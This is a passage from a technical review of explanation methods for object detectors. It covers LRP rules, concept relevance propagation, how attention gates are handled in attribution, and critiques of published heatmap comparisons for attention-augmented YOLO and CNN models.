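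The rule becomes unstable when large contributions cancel. If two inputs contribute 10 and −9, the sum is again 1.0, but the inputs now get a relevance of 10 and −9. Over many layers, such values make a heatmap noisy. The epsilon rule adds a small constant with the same sign as z_j to the denominator:

R_i←j = z_ij / (z_j + ε · sign(z_j)) · R_j

This prevents division by numbers close to zero, at the price of losing a little relevance in each layer. In practice ε is often as small as 0.000001, and the noise remains. Two other rules reduce it by favouring positive contributions. For a positive z_j, the gamma rule adds γ times each positive contribution to both the numerator and the denominator, and the z⁺ rule ignores negative contributions altogether. Applied to the three channels, the rules give:

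| Rule | Ladder | Red paint | Smoke | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon, ε near 0 | 0.80 | 0.40 | −0.20 | 1.00 |
| Epsilon, ε = 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.32 | −0.16 | 0.80 |
| Gamma, γ = 0.25 | 0.77 | 0.38 | −0.15 | 1.00 |
| z⁺ | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 | 1.00 |

Every row uses the same network and image, but the evidence against the truck disappears under the z⁺ rule. A comparison between two detectors therefore needs the same rules in both. Motzkus and colleagues note that nobody has established a best practice for LRP on detectors, so they use the usual rules for classifiers, with the epsilon rule in deep layers and a rule based on positive contributions in the backbone.

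Before applying LRP, Dreyer and colleagues merge each batch normalisation layer into the convolution before it, which improves the explanations without changing the network's output. Where parallel branches meet, they insert an explicit addition so that LRP can divide the relevance between the branches. In the first convolution, they spread relevance evenly over all connected pixels, which smooths the final heatmap. These steps all assume layers that add up weighted inputs. An attention module also multiplies computed values with each other, so LRP needs further rules to handle it.

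### From relevance to concepts

LRP assigns relevance to every channel it passes through on its way back to the pixels. Adding up a channel's relevance over all positions gives a score for the whole channel. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues built CRP on this in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*. To find where in the image a channel's evidence came from, CRP sets the relevance of all other channels in that layer to zero and continues the backward pass.

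In the truck example under the basic rule, keeping only the ladder channel means continuing with 0.8, which produces a heatmap of the ladder evidence alone. Doing the same for paint and smoke gives two more heatmaps. The three add up to the ordinary LRP heatmap because the sharing proportions depend only on the activations and weights, which haven't changed. An ordinary heatmap is thus the sum of the concept heatmaps, but it doesn't show how much each one contributed.

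Achtibat and colleagues describe a network that estimates people's age from photographs. For three faces in different age groups, the ordinary heatmaps all concentrated on the eyes, but the channels behind them differed. Large irises and round eyes supported the prediction of 3 to 7 years, a more visible white of the eye and the eyebrows supported 25 to 32, and wrinkles and tear sacs supported 60 and over. Similarly, adding an attention module to a detector might change which features of a truck it relies on without changing the heatmap.

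The traditional way to find example images for a channel is to search a dataset for those that activate it most strongly. Achtibat and colleagues found that a network doesn't always use a channel that is strongly activated. Their alternative, relevance maximisation, picks the images in which the channel had the highest relevance for a given output. It then crops each image to the part that the channel's own heatmap marks as important.

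A channel's examples depend on the class being explained. In YOLOv6, Dreyer and colleagues found a channel for wavy texture whose examples showed blankets for beds, feathers for birds and water for boats. A person still has to name each channel from its examples, and someone who saw only the boats might call this one "waves", which would be a poor name. Achtibat and colleagues admit that their names, such as "red spot" and "black eyes" for a channel in a bird classifier, are subjective.

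### One detection, step by step

Dreyer and colleagues illustrate L-CRP with a sheep that YOLOv5 detected in a photograph. The explanation starts from the sheep score of that box, with every other output set to zero. LRP then propagates the score backwards through the network. If it continues to the pixels, the resulting heatmap marks the head and the middle of the body. This is expected for a box around a sheep, and it doesn't show what the network recognised there.

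To find the concepts behind a detection, one sums the relevance of each channel at an intermediate layer, here the convolution in layer 7, and ranks the channels by the total. Channels 450 and 173 ranked highest. The example images found by relevance maximisation show bright fur for channel 450 and front views of animal faces, with ears sticking out to either side, for channel 173.

The last step is to continue the backward pass to the photograph with only one channel kept. Keeping channel 450 gives a heatmap of the fur evidence, and keeping channel 173 gives one for the face. The complete explanation is a ranked list of channels, each with a relevance score, a set of examples and a heatmap. It can distinguish a detector that relies on fur from one that relies on faces, even if both produce the same box with the same confidence.

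An explanation that shows only two channels is easy to read, but it may leave out much of the evidence. In YOLOv6 with the gamma rule, Dreyer and colleagues needed 18.1% of the channels on average to cover 80% of the relevance. That would be about 93 channels in a layer of 512.

### Do the ranked channels drive the detection?

Dreyer and colleagues tested their rankings on four networks. The medium version of YOLOv5 and the small version of YOLOv6 are detectors trained on COCO. UNet and DeepLabV3+ are segmentation networks, which label every pixel, and were trained on street scenes from CityScapes and on Pascal VOC 2012.

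For each of 100 random predictions, the team ranked the channels of a layer and then set them to zero one after another, beginning with the highest. If the ranking is faithful, the score of the explained box should fall quickly. They also ran the test in the opposite direction, beginning with all channels at zero and restoring the highest-ranked ones first, in which case the score should rise quickly. The area over or under the resulting curve, averaged over many layers, measures faithfulness, and higher is better. The results for the two detectors were:

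| Ranking method | YOLOv5, removing | YOLOv5, restoring | YOLOv6, removing | YOLOv6, restoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, epsilon rule | 2.43 | 2.79 | 1.42 | 1.42 |
| LRP, gamma rule | 2.07 | 2.63 | 1.34 | 1.72 |
| LRP, z⁺ rule | 1.89 | 2.49 | 1.23 | 1.66 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.81 | 2.37 | 1.11 | 1.25 |
| Gradient | 1.81 | 2.36 | 1.10 | 1.23 |
| Activation | 1.49 | 2.17 | 0.82 | 1.14 |

Ranking channels by activation came last every time. The team expected this, since a channel may respond strongly to a horse's rider while the detector is scoring the horse. All three LRP rules beat Grad-CAM on both detectors, but on DeepLabV3+ Grad-CAM did better than every LRP rule, with 3.79 for removal against 3.25 for the epsilon rule.

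The epsilon rule was the most faithful on YOLOv5, but it was noisier than the gamma rule. Its relevance scores varied more between objects of the same class in all four networks. Dreyer and colleagues recommend gamma as a compromise, though they chose the z⁺ rule, the least noisy of the three, for their work on context. Noise matters when comparing two models because it alone can make their relevance rankings differ.

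The experiments don't compare any of the four networks with and without an added attention module. They therefore support using L-CRP to rank channels within one detector, but they don't establish that its rankings are equally faithful before and after attention is added.

### How much of a concept lies outside the object?

A channel that helps to detect a surfboard might respond to the board, to the person standing on it or to the water. L-CRP's context score is the fraction of positive relevance in the channel's heatmap that falls outside the object's box, averaged over several detections. If 10 of 40 units of positive relevance lie outside the box, the fraction for that detection is 0.25. A score near 0 indicates a concept on the object, and a score near 1 indicates background.

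To check these scores, Dreyer and colleagues covered the backgrounds of 60 random detections with noise, grey or random colours, at full or half strength, and measured how much each channel's relevance changed. They used the 50 most relevant channels per class, in three layers of each network. If a channel's relevance drops from 0.4 to 0.1, its background sensitivity is (0.4 − 0.1)/0.4 = 0.75. A good context score should be close to this value.

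The root-mean-square gap between context score and sensitivity was 15.7 percentage points for L-CRP on YOLOv5 and 16.7 on YOLOv6. With Grad-CAM heatmaps, the gaps were 25.9 and 23.1 points, and with raw activations they were 37.7 and 41.4. Activations overestimate context because they aren't tied to one object. For example, YOLOv6 has a channel for the spotted skin of giraffes that responds to every giraffe in the picture, so when the explanation concerns one giraffe, the others count as background.

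Over all four networks, the correlation between the two measures was 69.4% for L-CRP, 65.1% for activations and 24.7% for Grad-CAM. Activations therefore rank channels by context almost as well as L-CRP, although their values are far too high. Following the relevance all the way to the pixels helps more on YOLOv5 than on YOLOv6. With the layer's own coarse relevance map instead, the gap grows to 21.9 points on YOLOv5 but is 16.9 points on YOLOv6, practically the same as for L-CRP.

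This check is limited because the sensitivity is itself a change in relevance, so the test partly measures the method's consistency with itself. Experiments that measure the detector's output are more convincing. The team noticed that YOLOv6 used channels for dog features when it detected frisbees. When they edited a dog out of a photograph, the detector no longer found the frisbee. Switching off the dog channels lowered the frisbee score by about 6% in images with dogs and barely changed it in images without them.

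The 6% drop is small compared with a missed detection. Other channels probably also carry information about the dog, and editing a photograph can change more than the dog. The result for surfboards was clearer. When the team switched off three of the 512 channels in one layer, all three related to people, YOLOv6 missed the surfboard in four images the team had selected. In the training data, 97% of images with a surfboard also contain a person, but only 5% of images with a person contain a surfboard. As expected, switching off surfboard channels affected the detection of people less.

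### Directions instead of channels

Motzkus and colleagues use directions, which are mixtures of channels that can also encode a concept. They start with images in which people have labelled a concept such as "wheel" and try three established ways of finding its direction. A concept activation vector (CAV) comes from a linear classifier that uses the layer's activations to separate images with wheels from images without. PatCAV uses the correlation between the activations and the labels. Net2Vec searches for channel weights that reproduce the outline of the wheels.

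The team then runs LRP from a detection back to the chosen layer, projects the relevance onto the direction, and continues LRP back to the pixels. The projection filters out relevance unrelated to the concept, so the total relevance no longer stays constant. They tested this on SSD, a single-stage detector, and on Faster R-CNN, both trained on COCO.

How well the heatmaps fitted the labelled concept depended on the layer and on the method used to find the direction. Net2Vec did best for most concepts, as expected since it learns from outlines, but PatCAV did better for plants. The directions were also more specific than the concepts they were named after. When Motzkus and colleagues sorted images by how strongly the "wheel" direction was involved, images with wheels of similar size and orientation on the same type of vehicle ended up together. They doubt that such a direction captures the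 general idea of a wheel.

They also found that when SSD detected a person, part of the relevance came from nearby surfboards, skis or stop signs. This agrees with the context effects in YOLOv6, but the evidence is a selection of heatmaps, which don't show how much the detections depended on these objects.

Directions can only find concepts that someone has labelled, while a ranking of channels can reveal one that nobody was looking for, such as a dog behind a frisbee. Labels help when comparing two detectors, however, because the same labelled images can be used to look for "ladder" in both networks. Channels would have to be matched first, since channel 450 in one network has no particular connection to channel 450 in another. With directions, each network would still need its own test of whether the direction found there represents ladders.

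## Can the explanation change because of how the method handles the module?

An explanation of a detection can change even when the network, image and box stay the same, because LRP's standard rules don't cover the products in an attention module and researchers have handled them in different ways. For example, if a feature of 4 and a gate of 0.5 produce an output of 2, there is no obvious way to divide the 2 between them, since the output would be 0 if either were 0.

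### A feature that sets its own gate

The simplest case is a feature z whose gate is the sigmoid of z itself, so the output is a = z × σ(z). For z = 2, the gate is 0.88 and the output is 1.76. If an explanation method treats the gate as a constant, the output is just z times a fixed number, and z receives a relevance of 1.76. Gradient-times-input, which multiplies each value by the gradient of the score, gives a different answer. Raising z also opens the gate further, so the gradient has a second term:

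z × da/dz = z·σ(z) + z²·σ′(z) = 1.76 + 0.42 = 2.18

The feature's relevance now exceeds the output being explained by 24%. Both numbers are calculated correctly. The gradient describes how the output would respond to a slightly larger z, while the constant-gate rule divides up the actual output.

In *MambaLRP*, Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024) derived this extra term for Mamba, a family of sequence models with many gates, and removed it by holding the sigmoid constant. They compared the total relevance with the output score in a language model and an image classifier. The two differed widely under gradient-times-input but nearly matched under the corrected rules, and the remaining gap came from bias terms.

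How much the two methods differ depends on z. At z = 6, the gate is almost fully open, and the constant-gate rule assigns 5.99 while gradient-times-input assigns 6.07. At z = −2, the constant-gate rule assigns −0.24, which equals the output, but gradient-times-input assigns +0.18, so even the signs differ. Many YOLO models apply z × σ(z), the activation function SiLU, after their convolutions, so the choice of method also affects detectors without attention modules.

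### How to divide a product

The most common rule for gates in attention modules gives all the relevance to the signal, the feature that the gate multiplies. Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, defend this rule for LSTMs, which read a text word by word and use gates to control their memory. They argue that gates control the flow of information and are not information themselves. They also justify the rule mathematically, by finding the nearest point at which the product of gate and signal is zero and assigning the relevance to the input that has to change to reach it. A sigmoid gate is never exactly zero, so that input is always the signal.

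Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, use the same rule for the squeeze-and-excitation modules in NFNets, a family of image classifiers. They reason that the gate has already had its effect by the time LRP starts. If it multiplies a smoke feature by 0.1, that feature contributes less to the next layer and gets less relevance anyway. The equation in their supplement multiplies the relevance by the gate again, so a gate of 0.5 would turn 2 units of relevance into 1, but the code next to it passes on both units.

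Lu, Odry and colleagues (2023), in *GAMER-MRIL identifies Disability-Related Brain Changes in Multiple Sclerosis*, reject this rule for their own network, which identifies patients with severe disability from three kinds of brain scan. It computes an attention weight for each kind of scan from the product of a signal branch and a gate branch. Since both branches help to determine the weight, Lu and colleagues divide the relevance R between them by absolute size:

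R_signal = |s| / (|s| + |g|) × R

R_gate = |g| / (|s| + |g|) × R

A third option is to split the relevance equally. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues do this where Mamba multiplies two branches, because gradient-times-input would credit each branch with the whole output and so double the total. For a feature of 4 and a gate of 0.5, the options give:

| Rule | Feature | Gate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
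| All to the signal | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| By absolute size | 1.78 | 0.22 | 2 |
| Equal split | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Gradient-times-input | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Dividing by absolute size makes sense for Lu and colleagues because the outputs of both their branches are limited in size. A detector's features usually have no upper limit. If someone multiplied every feature by 10 and adjusted the other weights to compensate, the detector would behave the same, but the feature's share in the table would rise from 1.78 to 1.98.

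Each team found support for its own rule. Arras and colleagues removed up to five words from film reviews, starting with the most relevant, and measured how far an LSTM's accuracy fell. LRP did as well as the best competing methods when all relevance went to the signal, but hardly better than removing words at random when relevance was split equally or by size. Lu and colleagues inverted the values in the brain regions that each map marked as most relevant. Once they inverted the top 40%, performance fell further with their full method than with the others they tested, including a version that differed only in sending all relevance to the signal. They had also used some of the data in this test to choose the model. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues report that the equal split worked better in Mamba than treating one of the two branches as constant.

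These results conflict less given how the gates differ. Mamba's gate is a SiLU, which can be zero or grow without limit, so it is unclear which factor is the switch and which is the signal. The gates in SE and CBAM are sigmoids that multiply a feature, as in an LSTM. By analogy, giving all relevance to the signal looks like the best default for these modules, although none of the three tests used a detector.

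However, the rule of giving all relevance to the signal can hide part of the image's influence on a detection. *RUDDER* (2018), a paper on reinforcement learning, objects that a network may use its gates even though they receive no relevance. Suppose a detector's channel has an activation of 3 on a truck and 1 on a pedestrian, and its gate is the sigmoid of their average, σ(2) = 0.88. If the truck's score uses only the gated activation at the truck's position, the channel contributes 3 × 0.88 = 2.64. The rule assigns 2.64 to the truck and nothing to the pedestrian. Gradient-times-input assigns 3.11 to the truck and 0.16 to the pedestrian, because the pedestrian's activation also raises the gate's value.

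Erasing the pedestrian lowers the average to 1.5, the gate to 0.82 and the truck's contribution to 2.45. A rule that gives all relevance to the signal keeps the heatmap on the truck but leaves out this influence, so a tighter heatmap could come from the rule alone.

Sometimes the software's defaults determine how the method handles the module. Arras and colleagues consider the LRP results in an earlier comparison by Ancona and colleagues inconclusive because that team used ordinary gradients for the product layers. *Latent Feature Attribution*, a documentation page for the LRP library LXT, describes how the library replaces gradients with LRP scores in the backward pass. If a new attention module has no LRP rule, software built this way may use the ordinary gradient instead, and the total relevance can grow without warning.

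### Rules for self-attention

Self-attention needs two further rules, one for the softmax, which turns comparison scores into attention weights, and one for multiplying these weights by the values. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) proposes a rule for each.

Take again the cell on a truck's wheel that gives its own value a weight of 0.7 and the ladder's a weight of 0.3. If the two values are 1 and 3, the output is

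0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 3 = 0.7 + 0.9 = 1.6

AttnLRP divides the 1.6 between the two terms as in any other sum, and then splits each term equally between its weight and its value. The wheel's weight and value get 0.35 each, and the ladder's get 0.45 each. With A for the weights, V for the values, O for the outputs and R for their relevance, the rule for one weight is

R(A_ji) = Σ_p A_ji V_ip × R_jp / (2·O_jp + ε)

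The equal split follows from Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. With a baseline of zero, the product is zero if either factor is removed, so each factor gets half the credit.

For the softmax, let x_i be a comparison score, s_i the weight it produces and R_i the relevance of that weight. The relevance of the score is then

x_i × (R_i − s_i × Σ_j R_j)

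Scores of 0.85 and 0 produce weights of about 0.7 and 0.3. The wheel's score gets a relevance of 0.85 × (0.35 − 0.7 × 0.8) = −0.18, and the ladder's gets 0. The wheel's relevance is negative because a higher score for it would take weight away from the ladder, whose value is larger. The total is no longer conserved, since the weights' relevance added up to 0.8 and the scores' adds up to −0.18. Achtibat and colleagues accept this because a softmax produces equal weights even when all scores are zero, so part of its output doesn't come from the scores.

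CP-LRP, an earlier method by Ali and colleagues, treats the attention weights as constants, so no relevance passes back through the softmax. The two values then get the full 0.7 and 0.9, and the queries and keys get nothing. Someone who used CP-LRP to rank the channels that form the queries would find them all irrelevant, even though they determine where the information comes from.

Achtibat and colleagues compared AttnLRP and CP-LRP on an image classifier, the vision transformer ViT-B-16. They removed the most relevant patches of each image first, then the least relevant first, and measured the area between the two resulting curves, where a larger area means a more faithful explanation. With the gamma rule in the linear layers, AttnLRP scored 6.19 and CP-LRP 6.06. With the epsilon rule in those layers, CP-LRP scored only 2.53. The rule for linear layers therefore mattered far more in this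 network than the treatment of attention. The treatment of attention mattered more in the language model LLaMa 2-7b, where AttnLRP scored 10.93 on Wikipedia text and CP-LRP 7.85. The study didn't include detectors, so it is unclear which result applies better to the area attention in YOLOv12.

### Different explanations for the same function

LRP can also give two networks different explanations when they compute the same function. Suppose a score is the sum of a ladder feature and a paint feature, both equal to 1. A network that adds them directly gives each a relevance of 1. Another network first computes twice the ladder, one ladder and one paint, and then the score

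2 − 1 + 1 = 2

The score is always the same as in the first network. But the z⁺ rule leaves out the −1 and splits the score of 2 in the ratio 2 to 1, so the ladder gets 1.33 and the paint 0.67. The epsilon rule, with ε near zero, still gives 1 to each. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) states that the z⁺ rule depends on how a function is implemented, and notes several ways to pass relevance through batch normalisation.

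An attention gate can cause the same problem. In the earlier folding example, two channels with constant gates contributed 1.8 and 0.6 to an output of 2.4. After folding, the basic LRP rule assigns the channels those same amounts. If the gates stay in place, giving all relevance to the signal produces the same result, but splitting it equally between signal and gate leaves the channels with 0.9 and 0.3. The other half goes to the gates, even though a plain layer could do the same computation without them.

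The usual remedy is canonisation, which means rewriting a network in a standard form that computes the same function, mostly by merging batch normalisation into convolutions as Dreyer and colleagues did. Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search*, measured how much it changes explanations. One of their models was EfficientNet-B0, an image classifier with squeeze-and-excitation gates, for which they gave all relevance to the signal. On ImageNet photographs, the scores before and after canonisation were:

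| Method | Share of relevance in the object's box | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Excitation Backprop | 0.79 → 0.72 | 0.24 → 0.27 |
| LRP, α2β1 | 0.79 → 0.73 | 0.29 → 0.20 |
| LRP, ε+ | 0.69 → 0.79 | 0.28 → 0.30 |

Excitation Backprop is equivalent to an LRP rule that counts only positive contributions. The α2β1 version doubles the weight of positive contributions and subtracts the negative ones. The ε+ version combines the epsilon and z⁺ rules. Higher is better in both columns.

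Canonisation raised the share of relevance inside the box by 0.10 with ε+ and lowered it by 0.06 or 0.07 with the other two methods, although the classifier's function did not change. In a study of attention modules, a rise of 0.10 would look like good evidence that the module had improved localisation. A comparison of two detectors therefore needs the same canonisation in both, and an inserted module can prevent this if it separates a convolution from its batch normalisation.

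Pahde and colleagues point out that methods based only on the gradient of the whole function don't have this problem, because two networks that compute the same function also have the same gradient. Gradient-times-input on the pixels is one of these methods, but it is also the one that assigned 2.18 to an output of 1.76.

### Reading Grad-CAM before or after the gate

Grad-CAM needs no special rule for a gate, but the analyst has to choose a layer, and with a module that can mean using the features either before or after the gate. For a spatial gate, the two can give quite different heatmaps.

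Suppose a channel is equal to 1 at two positions, the gate is (0.9, 0.1), and the score is the average of the gated values, 0.5. We hold the gate fixed, so no gradient flows through the network that computes it. After the gate, the activations are (0.9, 0.1) and the gradient is 0.5 at both positions. Grad-CAM's channel weight is therefore 0.5, and the heatmap is

0.5 × (0.9, 0.1) = (0.45, 0.05)

Before the gate, the activations are (1, 1) and the gradients are (0.45, 0.05). Grad-CAM averages the gradients to 0.25, which gives

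0.25 × (1, 1) = (0.25, 0.25)

The heatmap read after the gate is nine times as bright at the first position, while the other is uniform, even though both explain the same score of the same network. This difference is still visible after the usual rescaling.

A Grad-CAM map read directly after a spatial gate therefore displays the gate by construction. If the module had learned to open its gate on a patch of sky, the map would be bright there wherever the channel was active. The brightness still reflects a real contribution, because the first position supplies 0.45 of the score of 0.5. But if an engineer adds CBAM and the heatmap read right after it resembles the gate, the resemblance doesn't independently confirm that the module found the right object. The baseline has no gate at that point, so part of the difference between its heatmap and the CBAM model's comes from where the engineer read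 them.

FullGrad-CAM, which skips the averaging, gives (0.45, 0.05) on both sides of the gate. It is therefore safer for such a comparison, although it was less faithful than Grad-CAM in the COCO tests by Liu and colleagues. The two sides would differ if the gradient also flowed through the network that computes the gate, because the map before the gate would then contain the extra term from the first example.

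### When only the activations change

Some heatmaps don't use gradients at all and simply add up the channels of a layer. Even a constant channel gate can change these maps without changing anything the detector does. Suppose a ladder channel has an activation of 2 on the truck and a smoke channel has an activation of 2 in the sky, and the next layer multiplies both by 0.5. Each contributes 1 to the score. Now insert constant gates of 0.9 for the ladder and 0.1 for the smoke, and divide the next layer's weights by the same numbers:

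| | Ladder, on the truck | Smoke, in the sky |
|---|---|---|
| Activation without the gate | 2 | 2 |
| Activation after the gate | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| Next layer's weight, adjusted | 0.56 | 5 |
| Contribution to the score | 1 | 1 |

The activation map used to be equally bright on the truck and in the sky, and now it is nine times as bright on the truck as in the sky. Each image's score is unchanged, and LRP still gives each channel a relevance of 1 if all relevance goes to the signal. Grad-CAM doesn't change either, because the larger weight exactly offsets the smaller activation. Ranking the channels by activation would now put the ladder far ahead of the smoke, even though the detector uses both equally.

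Training probably won't adjust the next layer this neatly, so real cases will mix such rescaling with changes in what the detector uses. Still, when an activation map improves and Grad-CAM stays the same, as happened in three of the four defect classifiers in *Spatial Attention Supervision for Defect Localization*, the layer may just have been rescaled.

### Masking avoids the choice, at a cost

RISE and D-RISE avoid these problems because masking requires no gate rule, canonical form or choice of layer. Two networks that compute the same function get the same explanation if they receive the same masks. Masking also captures influences that pass through the gate. If a mask hides the pedestrian in the earlier example, the truck's contribution falls from 2.64 to 2.45, which the method records.

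The main drawback of perturbation methods is the computation they need. According to Achtibat and colleagues, LRP needs two forward passes and one backward pass in its memory-saving form, while even a fast perturbation method needs one forward pass for every patch of the image. Chormai and colleagues used a more thorough method, which estimates Shapley values by removing patches in random order. With 196 patches per image and 25 random orders, this takes about 4,900 forward passes per image, so they could run it on only a tenth of their 5,000 test images.

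Shapley sampling takes more computation than LRP but didn't give a clearly better explanation. Chormai and colleagues tested both on NFNet-F0, an image classifier with squeeze-and-excitation gates. They removed patches in order of relevance and measured the area under the resulting curve, where lower is better. LRP scored 3.64 and Shapley sampling 3.77, with an uncertainty of up to 0.13. Gradient-times-input scored 5.16, hardly better than a random order at 5.42. LRP's result supports giving all relevance to the signal in an image classifier with such gates, but the team didn't test another gate rule, so the result doesn't show how much this rule contributed.

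Ranking internal channels by perturbation takes even more computation, because one has to perturb each layer separately, whereas LRP covers every layer in the same backward pass.

Masks can also affect a detector with an attention module differently from one without it, because hiding part of the image changes the module's gates. If a mask lowers a channel's average from 2 to 1, a sigmoid gate on that average falls from 0.88 to 0.73 at every position, including those the mask left visible. A detector without the module lacks this response, so the two detectors' D-RISE heatmaps can differ even if both rely on the same evidence in ordinary photographs.

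## What do heatmaps made with and without attention show?

The claim that attention makes a network focus on the object rests largely on comparisons between heatmaps from networks with and without an attention module. In an early example from 2018, Woo and colleagues compared ResNet50 image classifiers with no attention module, with squeeze-and-excitation, and with CBAM. They ran Grad-CAM for the correct class on sixteen photographs from the ImageNet validation set. The CBAM network's heatmaps covered the objects better, and the team concluded that this network had learned to use information in those regions.

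Woo and colleagues don't explain how they chose the sixteen photographs, but they probably selected ones on which CBAM did well. They printed each network's score for the correct class, between 0 and 1, next to the heatmaps. The order is the same in all sixteen cases, with CBAM highest and plain ResNet50 lowest. This would be surprising in a random sample, because CBAM reduced the classifier's error by only 1.9 points overall. Even if half of all photographs showed this order, sixteen random ones would all show it only once in 65,536 draws.

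In some of these photographs, plain ResNet50 hardly recognised the object. Its scores for the correct class were 0.07 in one and 0.01 in another, while the CBAM network's were 0.99 and 0.60. Grad-CAM can still produce a heatmap for a score of 0.01, and rescaling makes it look as bright as any other, but it explains a class that the network almost certainly didn't predict.

The choice of layer is also unclear. Woo and colleagues used the "last convolutional outputs", and CBAM sits in every block of their network, including the last. They don't specify whether they read the features before or after CBAM's gates, and that choice alone can change a heatmap.

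The conference version of the paper, *Convolutional Block Attention Module* (Woo, 2018), adds a fairer test. It used 50 random photographs that both plain ResNet50 and the CBAM network classified correctly. For each one, 25 people saw the photograph, its label and the regions where each network's heatmap was at least 0.6, in shuffled order, and chose the region that seemed more class-discriminative. CBAM received 667 of the 1,250 votes, the baseline received 288, and 295 were ties. Excluding ties, 70% of the votes were for CBAM.

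This is reasonable evidence that the two networks' heatmaps differ in a way people notice. The votes cover only 50 photographs and one trained network of each kind, so another pair of training runs might give a different result. Woo and colleagues don't break the votes down by photograph, so much of the majority vote could come from a minority of photographs where the difference was clear. The cut-off at 0.6 also makes the visible region depend on how sharply a heatmap peaks. Woo and colleagues call the result improved interpretability, but the participants judged which region looked right and could not know which region the network used.

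### The same comparison for detectors

In *YOLOSA*, Li and Huang (2022) compared heatmaps from one detector with different attention modules. They added each module to the neck of YOLOv5l, the large version of YOLOv5, just before the head. The three modules were the channel attention from squeeze-and-excitation, CBAM, and their own LFSa, which applies self-attention along the rows and columns of each channel. They kept the other training settings the same, including the random seed, so the comparison is cleaner than the one in *FireRescue*, where the upsampler also changed.

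The heatmaps were compared by eye on a few photographs. With LFSa, the bright regions filled more of each object and less of the background. The other models' heatmaps had bright spots in the background, and in one photograph the heatmap for channel attention was far off the object. The differences in accuracy were small. On COCO, mAP50–95 was 48.2 for the unmodified detector, 48.3 with channel attention, 48.5 with CBAM and 48.9 with LFSa. Channel attention did not make the detector less accurate, even though its heatmap looked the worst.

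Li and Huang made the heatmaps with Eigen-CAM, which displays the main component of a layer's activations without starting from a detection. This component is the mixture of channels that accounts for most of the activation. Like other activation maps, the heatmap can therefore change when constant gates merely rescale the channels. With Eigen-CAM, the change can be abrupt. For example, if the gates weaken a dominant smoke channel until a ladder channel becomes the main component, the heatmap can jump from the sky to the truck.

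In another row of the figure, Li and Huang removed everything outside the boxes from the heatmaps and rescaled the rest within each box. These heatmaps can show how activation is distributed within an object, but not whether a module reduced the use of background, because the activation outside the boxes has been removed.

Hung and Rodriguez (2025), in *A Comparative Study of YOLOv8 to YOLOv11 Performance in Underwater Vision Tasks*, give average scores instead of a few examples, but they compare whole detectors. They trained the small versions of YOLOv8, YOLOv9, YOLOv10 and YOLO11 on photographs of coral diseases and of fish, using 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the training images. YOLO11 has attention in its backbone and YOLOv8 doesn't, but the two differ in many other parts. The team set the Grad-CAM layer by hand for each version. In all versions, the heatmaps still highlighted features that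 weren't directly linked to the objects.

The study rates the heatmaps with an "Average BBox IoU". Hung and Rodriguez don't define this score, but it presumably measures how well the highlighted region overlaps the object's box. The results for YOLOv8 and YOLO11 were:

| | Coral, 25% of data | Coral, 100% | Fish, 25% of data | Fish, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap score, YOLOv8 | 0.505 | 0.497 | 0.680 | 0.566 |
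| Heatmap score, YOLO11 | 0.531 | 0.551 | 0.669 | 0.549 |
| mAP50–95, YOLOv8 | 0.512 | 0.674 | 0.698 | 0.783 |
| mAP50–95, YOLO11 | 0.509 | 0.695 | 0.715 | 0.796 |

With all the training data, YOLO11 was more accurate than YOLOv8 on both datasets, but its heatmap score was higher only on coral. On fish, increasing the training data from 25% to 100% made all four versions more accurate but lowered their heatmap scores. The heatmap tables also include their own mAP50–95 values, which don't match the main results. For example, YOLOv9 on coral is listed at 0.313 instead of 0.705.

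Hung and Rodriguez attribute the disagreement to Grad-CAM, which assumes a single class prediction, whereas a YOLO model produces outputs for every grid cell. They also conclude that YOLO models often focus too much on the background. But if Grad-CAM is unreliable for these detectors, a bright background in its heatmaps is weak evidence that the detectors rely on the background.

### Heatmaps without a baseline

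Some researchers say attention improves explanations, although they explain only the model that has it. In *Interpretable Plant Leaf Disease Detection Using Attention-Enhanced CNN*, Singh, Sharma and Dey (2025) added CBAM after each of the five pooling layers of VGG16, an image classifier, and trained the resulting model to recognise leaf diseases. They explained its predictions for grape leaves with Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and several LRP rules. They also displayed CBAM's spatial weights.

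The LRP heatmaps were sparser than the others and matched the diseased regions well. Two variants that spread relevance evenly in the first layer picked out lesions and discoloured patches most sharply and suppressed the background and leaf veins. This comparison helps in choosing an explanation method for the CBAM network, but it doesn't show what CBAM changed, because Singh and colleagues didn't explain an unmodified VGG16 in the same way. That network might have produced the same sharp heatmaps with these LRP rules. Their accuracy table doesn't include an unmodified VGG16 either.

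A baseline with a different architecture can't isolate the effect of attention. *Proof of Concept for Mammography Classification with Enhanced Compactness and Separability Modules* (Dahes, 2025) compared a small classifier trained from scratch with two larger, pretrained networks that had channel attention. The more accurate of the large networks reached 98.7% accuracy, against 95.9% for the small one. The comparison doesn't include either large network without attention, so if a large network's heatmaps looked better than the small one's, the reason could be the architecture or the pretraining.

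### Turning "on the object" into a number

The pointing game replaces judgement by eye with a count. For each detection, one finds the brightest point of the heatmap and checks whether it lies inside the object's box. If so, it counts as a hit:

pointing game = hits / (hits + misses)

The energy-based version uses the whole heatmap. With H_i for the value of pixel i, after setting any negative values to zero, it is

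energy score = (sum of H_i inside the box) / (sum of H_i over the image)

A heatmap can do well on one score and badly on the other. Suppose a coarse heatmap has the values 5 and 1 inside a truck's box and 4, 4, 4 and 2 outside it. The brightest point is in the box, so the heatmap is a hit in the pointing game, but its energy score is only 6/20 = 0.30. A heatmap with 4, 4, 4 and 3 inside the box and 5 outside is a miss in the pointing game, but its energy score is 15/20 = 0.75.

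Both scores tend to be higher for large objects. A heatmap that is equally bright everywhere gets an energy score of 0.60 when the box covers 60% of the image and 0.02 when it covers 2%. This can distort a comparison if attention helps a detector to find more small objects. For example, the old detector might find 100 trucks with an average energy score of 0.6. The new one finds the same 100, with identical heatmaps, plus 20 distant trucks with an average of 0.2. Its overall average is

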